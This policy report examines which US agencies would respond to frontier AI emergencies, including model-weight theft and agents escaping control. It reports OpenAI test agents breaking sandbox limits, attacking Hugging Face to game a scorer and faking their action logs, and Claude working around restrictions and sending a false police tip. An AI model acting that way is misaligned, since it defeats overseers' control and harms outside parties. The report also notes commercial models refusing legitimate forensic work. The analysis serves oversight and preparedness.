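At hour twelve, the FBI traces some of the agent's traffic to a frontier model that a US developer runs on its own servers. The agent seems to be using several hundred customer accounts, some of them stolen. The developer can close the accounts it is sure about or take the whole model offline, which would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it, possibly including their security teams. Somebody has to weigh those harms, but the plans do not assign anyone to do it. The closest they come is giving the FBI the task of disrupting the threat. The FBI can ask the developer to take the model offline, and the developer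 may well agree. The response plans do not settle whether any official could order it to, which is a question of emergency powers.

It is also unclear who calls the developer. The FBI wants evidence, CISA wants technical details to pass on to victims, and the Super Intelligence Force has already told the labs to report incidents to it. CAISI's staff may have tested the model and may know how it behaves, but the centre has no role in these plans because it did not exist when the government wrote them. The developer's engineers could easily end up giving all four organisations the same briefing.

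By hour twenty the developer has closed the accounts and the attacks have stopped. The agent may be finished, but it may also have switched to another company's model or be waiting on a machine nobody has checked. CISA can help each hospital clean its network, and the FBI can examine the servers it has seized, but neither is responsible for judging whether the agent is still active anywhere. The banks want to reconnect before the next business day. Under the plans, each bank and hospital decides for itself when to reconnect, and one that does so too early could let the agent back in to the others.

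### Whether the cause matters

All-hazards planning uses one set of structures to deal with the effects of any disaster, whatever the cause. FEMA has worked this way since President Carter gave it responsibility for both natural disasters and civil defence in 1979. The approach has several advantages. A patient whose records are offline needs the same care after a storm, a ransomware attack or an AI attack. Planners are bad at predicting the next disaster, and responders do better with procedures they have used before.

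The outages of November 2026 support this view. Within days of each other, a communications failure grounded flights nationwide, and Microsoft and several major banks had outages. Officials told a House hearing that they did not believe the outages were a coordinated attack, and Clayton blamed maintenance and technical changes. Controllers did not need to know the cause to land the planes. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told the hearing controllers had landed more than 4,000 planes without incident. Mullin was defending his own side's performance, and he said that every relevant cabinet member took part, which leaves open who was in charge. But grounding flights is a sensible response to a communications failure, whatever the cause.

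Special plans can also hinder a response. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, officials had to follow both the bottom-up National Response Framework and a separate oil spill plan that puts federal officials in charge from the start. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, said afterwards that trying to reconcile the two during a disaster was likely to produce a worse response. A stand-alone AI plan could cause the same problem.

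In the hospital example, the all-hazards argument holds up well for the first eight hours but is much weaker from hour twelve. By then the right next step depends on whether a customer is misusing the model, a thief is running a stolen copy or the model has escaped from its developer. The cause also determines when it is safe to reconnect, because the attack could resume over the restored connection, which is not a risk after a flood. Human hackers pose some of the same problems, which is one reason the government wrote a separate cyber plan.

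A general plan also doesn't help if responders don't think to use it. In October 2001, somebody mailed letters laced with anthrax, including one to the Senate. The government had an all-hazards plan with a terrorism annex, but a review of the response found that participants were mostly unaware of how useful it could be. The Capitol Police ended up hiring an outside consultant to take command.

FEMA's preparation for the Y2K problem, the fear that older software would fail when the year 2000 arrived, is a better model. FEMA kept the general response plan, wrote a supplement for computer failures, and worked through the details with states and other agencies beforehand. Y2K was easier to plan for than an AI incident because everyone knew the date and the fault. Still, a short AI supplement that assigned the decisions at hours twelve and twenty would fix most of what goes wrong in the example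 without changing the medical response.

### What Congress asked for in 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess the risk of events that could seriously set back human civilisation, including accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technologies. It also required an annex to the federal operational plans explaining how to meet people's basic needs in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test that annex.

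The main public result is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the research organisation RAND wrote for the department. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and treats AI largely as something that could make the other dangers worse. The assessment was useful for getting AI onto the list of catastrophic risks. However, no annex that assigns roles for an AI catastrophe appears to be public. The annex Congress described would not necessarily fill that gap, because it concerns feeding and sheltering people, which existing plans already do well.

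### Treating AI as critical infrastructure

Another proposal deals more directly with the developer. The government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and finance, and assigns each a federal agency to work with. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants AI added as another sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes a broad sector that would include frontier models, their weights, data centres and chips. Companies in a recognised sector can get threat intelligence, security software and help with incident response, often free. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argues for CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that spread from one industry to another.

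In the example, this would give the developer one familiar agency to call at hour twelve. CISA would also know in advance which hospitals and banks depended on the model. But the proposal is mostly about protecting AI companies from attack, and the developer needs somebody to tell it whether to switch off its product. An agency does not get the authority to make that decision just by being designated a sector's lead.

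Getting the designation could take years. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop to expect a turf war because every agency has to agree on who leads. The space industry has run into the same problem in its long campaign for that status. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually, but warned that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function.

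Two options would be quicker. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended involving AI companies in rewriting CISA's incident playbooks and holding regular exercises with them. Under ANCHOR-CI, a programme that the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors and call urgent meetings with them, so CISA could bring in the frontier developers without waiting for a seventeenth sector.

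## Who would act if a frontier model were stolen?

The FBI would investigate the theft, the intelligence agencies would look for the stolen copy, and CISA would warn the companies the thief was most likely to attack. Those roles are fairly clear, but it is much less clear whether the developer would have to report the theft to any of these agencies. No agency is responsible for tracking a stolen model for as long as it stays dangerous. No theft of weights from a leading US developer has become public, so nobody knows how well these arrangements would work.

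### Why stolen weights are worse than stolen data

After an ordinary data breach, the company replaces the stolen passwords and card numbers, so the thief's copy loses most of its value. A developer can't cancel a stolen model this way. Even if the developer trains a better model, the stolen copy will keep working as before.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people were already passing copies to each other directly. The leak seems to have done little harm, mostly because LLaMA was weak by today's standards.

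A thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo that. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) did this to one of Meta's later models for less than $200. Doing it to a frontier model would cost more, but anyone able to steal one could presumably afford it. The developer's other protections, such as filtering requests and closing suspicious accounts, only cover use through its own servers, so they wouldn't affect a thief running the model elsewhere.

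The harm may also come months later. A criminal gang might use the model at once, but a foreign intelligence service would probably keep quiet and use it to look for software flaws to exploit later. The victims may never learn a stolen model was involved. But the thief's advantage shrinks as commercially available models catch up, which helps the defenders.

### Discovery

Suppose a security engineer at an AI developer notices that an internal account has been sending encrypted data to a rented server for nine days. The total is about the size of the company's newest model. The government has not been involved so far, because detecting a theft is the developer's job.

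Developers don't always spot intruders quickly. In April 2026 a few members of a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They got in through an outside vendor's systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was a third-party contractor. They were still using the model regularly when Bloomberg broke the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that they took the weights. Unauthorized access is far easier to fix than stolen weights, because a developer can shut off access to a model on its own servers.

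Anthropic did better in October, when a security start-up called Cathedral tested its defences. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral told it, and that it closed off the access the same day. The agents reached pay details and Slack messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach the weights.

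The government now offers developers some help through the security partnerships that the White House ordered in NSPM-11, which were due by about 3 October 2026. These can include the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center, which Horizon places in the same part of the agency that already works with those contractors. A partnership might also reveal a theft if the NSA overheard foreign officials discussing the model's weights. But companies can decline to take part, and the public text doesn't specify what the NSA should do after a theft.

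### The first call

A company whose frontier model was stolen would probably call the FBI. OpenAI did so after it found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference-room television on 30 September 2026. The company traced the device to one of its engineers with the help of its own models and put a camera in the room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken any model weights.

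*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Attorney General called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security, but the charge was trying to intercept conversations. Nine days from discovery to arrest is quick, though the FBI had a device to examine and a suspect who kept coming back to the same room. A thief who stole model weights would have plenty of time in nine days to spread copies across several countries.

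OpenAI chose to call. A developer that had lost its weights might hesitate, out of embarrassment or because it feared that officials would interfere with its business. State laws on data breaches wouldn't force it to speak up, since they protect personal information. No federal statute appears to deal specifically with stolen weights. These are the rules that come closest:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would a theft count if nobody had been hurt yet? |
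|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 | Listed companies, to the public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Probably, but the Attorney General can delay disclosure on national security grounds |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Larger companies in critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours, under a rule that CISA had not finished when 2026 began | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer |
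| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, the theft must have led to death or injury |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Five days | Yes |

California's legislature had the theft of model weights in mind when it wrote its rule, but a developer has to report a theft only after somebody has been hurt, when a warning may come too late to do much good. An American developer could therefore have a clearer duty to report a theft to the European Union than to California or the US government.

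The Super Intelligence Force has also told AI labs to report incidents to it. A lab would be unwise to ignore this instruction, but it is weaker than a law with a deadline and a penalty, and the labs may not know which incidents it covers.

### The investigation

Under PPD-41, the FBI leads the search for the culprit. If the rented server is in Virginia, agents can get a warrant and seize it quickly. If it is abroad, they need help from the local police. A friendly government might give that help within days, but a hostile one would probably refuse.

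The Economic Espionage Act is one of two laws that prosecutors would mainly rely on. It covers theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government, or knew that it would. A closed model's weights should easily count as a trade secret, provided the developer took reasonable steps to protect them.

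The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, which covers an outside hacker more clearly than a dishonest employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to open a file don't break this law by opening it for a bad reason. An engineer whose job included handling the weights might therefore face only the trade-secret charges.

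The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how long such a case can take and how hard it is to prove a foreign government's involvement. Ding began uploading confidential files to his personal account in May 2022, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), and took more than two thousand pages. The FBI arrested him in March 2024. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but in August the judge threw out all the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

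*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. The files he stole concerned chips and the systems Google uses to train large models, and there is no suggestion that he took model weights.

Ding was arrested 22 months after his first upload. That may be fast enough to punish a thief and deter the next one, but it is far too slow to limit the damage from a stolen model. Responders also can't wait for the kind of proof the judge wanted. If they think there is a 60% chance that a foreign government has the weights, they should already be warning that government's likely targets.

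Export controls add a third possible charge, since sending controlled technology abroad without a licence is a crime. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department again turned to export controls, this time to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. These controls work well on a company that wants to obey the law, but a thief would ignore them.

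### Finding the copy and warning the targets

While the FBI looks for the thief, the intelligence agencies have to work out who has the stolen copy. PPD-41 puts the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of intelligence support, and under NSPM-11 the director must prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI. The NSA might intercept messages about the weights. The CIA might hear from a source that a foreign laboratory has a new model that seems too good to be its own work.

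Somebody would then have to check whether that model is the stolen one or was built from it. The developer's own engineers could probably tell from its quirks. CAISI could also help, since it has tested several leading American models and evaluated foreign ones such as DeepSeek V4, according to Horizon. But Trump's June directives don't give CAISI this job.

CISA is the obvious agency to warn hospitals, banks and power companies, but it is short of people. Horizon wrote in June 2026 that the agency had lost about a third of its staff over the past year and was on its third acting director.

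The FBI, CISA and the developer could easily disagree about whether to send the warning at all. The FBI may want to watch the rented server for a few more days in case the thief logs in. CISA would want companies to start patching that night, and the developer might prefer to wait until it was sure what had been stolen. The intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people of threats to their lives, but that duty doesn't cover a bank with vulnerable software. None of these bodies can overrule the others, so the decision would go to the White House, where it might take a few hours or a few days.

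The longest-lasting gap is in follow-up. Six months after the theft, the FBI may still have an open case and the NSA may still be monitoring communications, but neither has to tell hospitals whether the danger has passed. No agency has to check whether the stolen model is still a threat as other models improve. Someone should have that job, and a small team would probably be enough.

### What the government can still do

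The government could still make the stolen copy less useful. The most promising way is to secure the software a thief might attack. The developer still has the model, so it can let defenders use it to find and fix flaws before the thief can exploit them. The Treasury's clearinghouse could coordinate the patches. This works whoever the thief is and doesn't require finding the stolen files.

Denying the thief computing power would hinder some thieves more than others. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, although running thousands of copies at once still takes a data centre. A criminal gang would probably have to rent one, and American cloud companies could look out for suspicious customers. Commerce's export-control bureau can stop a foreign company from buying more American chips, but it can't do anything about the chips the company already has. These measures would barely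 affect a large foreign government in the short run.

Sanctions are slow too, but they can reach people whom the FBI can't arrest. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That case is a closer parallel to stolen weights than Ding's, because the stolen goods were digital weapons. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight "zero-day exploits", techniques for attacking software through flaws that have no patch yet. The State Department and the Treasury sanctioned a Russian broker that advertises such tools to customers including the Russian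 government. Sanctions might deter future buyers, but they don't recover the stolen exploits.

In October 2026, nearly four and a half years after Ding's first upload, the State Department used the same law to sanction five Chinese firms connected to him. Americans may no longer make significant investments in those firms. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in reply, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The president would have to weigh such retaliation before acting against a government that had stolen a model.

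The military could also respond. US Cyber Command, whose commander also runs the NSA, could break into the thief's network and try to delete the weights. That might be worth trying in the first hours, when there may be only one copy. Later, it would probably miss some copies, and it would show the thief how the Americans got in. The president would ultimately decide, and the response plans don't specify what evidence he should have first.

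### Distillation

People often call a model stolen when a competitor has distilled it. The competitor uses many accounts to ask the model a great many questions, then trains its own model on the answers. The new model imitates some of the original's abilities, but the competitor never gets the original's weights.

Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese competitors of training models on their models' answers, and that the law on this is less clear than the law on stealing trade secrets. This is partly because a developer sells these answers to its customers, so it can hardly call each one a secret. It usually has a stronger case that the competitor broke its terms of service or opened accounts under false names.

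NSPM-11 covers distillation in the same sentence as other threats to advanced AI. That makes sense for prevention, but the response to distillation should be quite different. A developer that notices distillation can cut off the answers by closing the accounts, so it rarely needs urgent help from the government. Distillation may matter a great deal for competition with China, but it would usually fall outside the definition of a frontier AI emergency.

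### How hard it is to steal a model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is still the usual starting point for judging how well a developer protects its models. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs with about $1,000 to spend.
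- Level 2 stops a lone professional with about $10,000.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, or roughly ten experts with $1 million and several months.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hackers, or roughly a hundred people with $10 million and a year.
- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might put a thousand people and $1 billion into a single theft over several years.

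RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from the national security agencies. NSPM-11 now offers some of that help. Developers have also tightened their own defences. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives staff more time to notice a theft like the one in the example.

The attackers have probably improved faster. RAND measured them by the people, months and dollars they had, but AI agents have made all three a much worse guide to what attackers can do. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 of model usage to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. A real developer's weights should be much better guarded than that network, so this result doesn't show that anyone with $168 can steal a frontier model. But a small gang with good AI agents may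 now be able to attempt what RAND expected only from a state, and a developer that reached level 3 by 2024 standards should not assume that it still meets that level.

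## Who acts when an AI system escapes its developer's control?

So far, mostly the companies involved have acted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI stopped the test they came from, and the two companies worked out what had happened. The FBI got a report and the White House got a briefing, but there is no public sign that any federal official took charge. In October, three agencies asked developers to report such incidents to the government. Reporting is voluntary, and a developer that reports an incident still can't be sure which agency will lead the response.

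### What happened in July 2026

To measure how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on problems from a test called ExploitGym. It turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face without instructions from anyone at OpenAI.

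In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The figures are approximate because the researchers' data missed a small part of the activity and they relied on AI tools to read most of the rest. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

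OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- Late May: An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who handled the next incident did not grasp how much this mattered.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
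- 4 and 5 July: The agents' activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service. The security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
- 8 July: The agents were exchanging messages again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose AI it was.
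- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public. It had already briefed the Trump administration, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026).

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. OpenAI's technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts the first contact at around 20 July. Both could be right if Reuters' sources did not count a routine customer enquiry.

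It is debatable whether this was a loss of control, but it seems to count as one. The agents clearly acted outside what OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them, but it did not know for more than a week, so it could not stop them promptly. The incident would probably not have met the stricter definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which is concerned with failures of oversight that could have catastrophic consequences.

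### What the government did

The FBI was probably the first federal agency to hear about the attack. Hugging Face called the bureau before learning from OpenAI whose agents were responsible, according to Reuters' source. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the bureau declined to comment.

The White House knew of OpenAI's role by 21 July, if the Inquirer's source is right. Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Kratsios runs a policy office that has no incident responders.

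There seems to be no public record of when CISA or CAISI learned of the attack or what they did about it, though they may have helped quietly. Under PPD-41, CISA would have led the technical help for Hugging Face if officials had rated the incident as significant. Officials could reasonably have decided that it wasn't, because Hugging Face found only limited access to internal data and no tampering with its public models. CAISI had an agreement to test OpenAI's models, so its staff might have recognised the behaviour, but no plan required anyone to ask them.

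Congress got involved after the danger had passed. At the end of July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how it secures and monitors its tests. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms.

A lead agency could not have prevented the break-in, since nobody outside OpenAI had seen the early signs, but it might have shortened what followed. From 16 July, the government could have known that a large group of AI agents with no known owner had attacked an American company. Only a few developers had models that could plausibly do this, and an official could have phoned each of them that afternoon and asked them to check their logs. OpenAI's agents were still active at the time. They attacked the company's own internal networks between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained full administrator access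 to a research cluster. A call might have shortened the incident by three days. There is no public sign that anybody made one, and no official was responsible for doing so.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting commercial AI models to help investigate the attack, a problem that a well-connected official might have solved in an hour. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from a criminal planning one, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Trump's June order gave CISA the task of getting defensive tools to hospitals, utilities and small banks, but that would not obviously have covered an AI company during an attack.

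Still, the incident is better evidence for monitoring AI systems properly than for naming a lead agency, because monitoring could have raised an alarm sooner than any federal agency could have responded. OpenAI already had a system for reading its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

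### Who decided that it was over

OpenAI first treated the problem as solved in early July, when it rebuilt the damaged service and restarted the tests. The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI had made the mistake Gruetzemacher warned about, lifting containment too early, although the security team did not yet know there was anything to contain.

The attack on Hugging Face then wound down, partly on its own. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it described this work on 16 July, it could account only for its own systems, and the same swarm was still uncontained inside OpenAI.

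After 19 July, OpenAI made the decisions. It quarantined the weights of the model that had driven most of the attack, a model it had only used internally. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. By 26 August it was slowly restarting some research under tighter controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. It paused training again in September. OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart, because no federal official is responsible for approving a restart or checking that it is safe.

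OpenAI has since written clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible and more specific than anything the government has published on the question.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own networks or the company's handling of the incident. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A government investigator with a right to enter would not have that concern. Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI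 to make this level of detail public.

### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

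In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's handlers marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Very little harm came of this, but the police had good reason to be angry. Anthropic could check whether Claude was still submitting tips, but not whether a detective had acted on one. Only the police could check that, and for about two months they didn't know they needed to. An incident like this isn't over until the people affected have looked for damage, so they need to hear about it early, even if the developer is confident that nothing serious happened.

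When the affected website belongs to a federal civilian agency, CISA has a clear role, because it already protects those systems. A city police department has no such obvious contact. The FBI might look into a false murder tip, but it would be an odd choice to lead an inquiry into why a model had sent one.

### The October guidance

A week later, NIST's CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA published the government's main response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices apply above all to agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, which closely matches OpenAI's test.

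The three agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident doesn't have to involve hacking or hurt anyone outside the company. An agent that moves money without permission would qualify, and one that sends the police a false tip probably would too. There is also a category for near-misses, which would cover what OpenAI's staff saw in late May if that did not already count as an incident.

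The new definition describes a runaway agent much better than NSPM-11 does. It is also broader than loss of control, since it includes agents that the operator can switch off immediately. That breadth makes sense for guidance meant to catch problems early.

However, the definition is hard to apply early in an incident because it depends on whether somebody told the agent to act, and responders may not find that out for days. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was a criminal's tool or a developer's runaway test. Only the second would be a control incident, but both would need the same response on the first day. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) also described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the document itself has no such condition. A company that read only the announcement might not report an agent that it caught before it escaped.

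The ten practices fall into five stages:

- Prepare: Limit what agents can reach, build ways to shut them down quickly, and run drills. Companies should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent is causing trouble.
- Detect: Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works.
- Respond: Preserve and analyse the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
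- Recover: Verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents run again.
- Report: Coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Several of these measures would have helped in July. A company that verified its containment before restarting might have caught the agents in the first week of the month. If Hugging Face had suspected OpenAI, it could have sent its evidence through a channel for outside reports. The agencies also advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security, which is realistic after this year.

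A company should therefore tell the people affected by a control incident, the government and the public, but it does not have to tell any of them. The NSA wrote that the agencies "strongly encourage" companies to adopt the practices, but a developer breaks no rule by ignoring the ninth, "Notify Government". The Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents is more direct, but nobody has published a penalty for ignoring it.

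The document is also advice to companies, so it could not settle what the government does next. It gave the three organizations that wrote it no authority over one another or over developers, and the FBI is not one of them. A company could know which office to notify and still not know who would be running the response an hour later.

The agencies left a common scale for the severity of control incidents to future work. Until they produce one, each developer has to set its own threshold for a serious incident, and officials have no agreed point at which an incident becomes the government's responsibility. The scale that agencies use for cyber incidents could work for an AI agent that attacks computer networks, but it would be little use for the Philadelphia tip.

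### Where a developer must report

The legal duties to report a loss of control come from states and from Europe. Each uses its own definition.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery | Would July's incident have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Arguably |
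| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the rules reach a model that OpenAI used only internally |

California's law covers loss of control only when somebody dies or is injured, which didn't happen in July. But a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions to fool a check that they wrongly treated as part of the scoring. The state could argue that this fits the clause, and OpenAI could reply that a few small fakes in a hacking test do not show a risk of catastrophe.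 The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers rarely publish how many they used. If OpenAI did file a report, the public might not know, because California keeps these reports confidential.

The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. Nobody was hurt, no network was breached, and it would be hard to see it as a step towards catastrophe. The police would have had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill, as they did.

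These deadlines would not have changed much in July even if all of them had applied. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident one day after it linked its agents to the attack, sooner than any of the laws would have required. The long delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, and a reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Much of Anthropic's delay also came before discovery. A duty to report near-misses might help more, since OpenAI's staff had seen some of the warning signs by late May.

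### What happens after the report

NIST's workshop slides treat reporting and response separately, and the offices in the table illustrate the difference. A regulator that receives a report can ask questions, fine the developer for filing late and publish lessons for others. It would not normally help a victim rebuild its servers or persuade a cloud company to disconnect a customer at short notice. California's choice of its emergency office is better in this respect because that office already coordinates disaster response, but it has no authority outside the state.

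In July the companies needed very little government help because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could end the incident by stopping the runs, and Hugging Face was willing and able to work with it. The response would have been much harder if the agents had copied a model's weights to rented servers in several countries. Somebody would then have had to find the servers, ask each hosting company to shut them down and decide what to do about any company that refused. Several agencies could start this work under their existing powers, but each could reasonably assume that another already had.

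## Do plans for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks cover AI-enabled ones?

The plans cover patient care, the criminal investigation and the clean-up, whether or not an AI helped the attacker. But they don't appear to make anyone responsible for the AI itself. If a chatbot helped somebody start an outbreak, no plan clearly assigns an official to look for other users who got the same help, or to get the model fixed. The plans date from 2023 or earlier, and since then one of the offices behind them has closed and another has lost most of its staff.

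### Who leads today

FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) applies to any outbreak that could overwhelm the states, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the public health and medical response and decides whether it needs help from other departments. States and cities keep most of the legal powers, so neighbouring states can respond differently to the same disease.

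The FBI leads the criminal investigation of a suspected attack. US policy is to treat any possible terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction as real until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI's director, decides otherwise. This should get the FBI involved early, while doctors are still unsure whether an outbreak is natural. FBI agents and disease investigators then work together, since both need to know where the patients have been. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for cleaning up contaminated land and public infrastructure, according to FEMA.

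A biological attack would therefore have at least two leads, one for the health response and one for the criminal investigation. The annex lets the president choose an overall coordinator, which is reasonable for a plan that has to cover both a new strain of flu and a terrorist attack.

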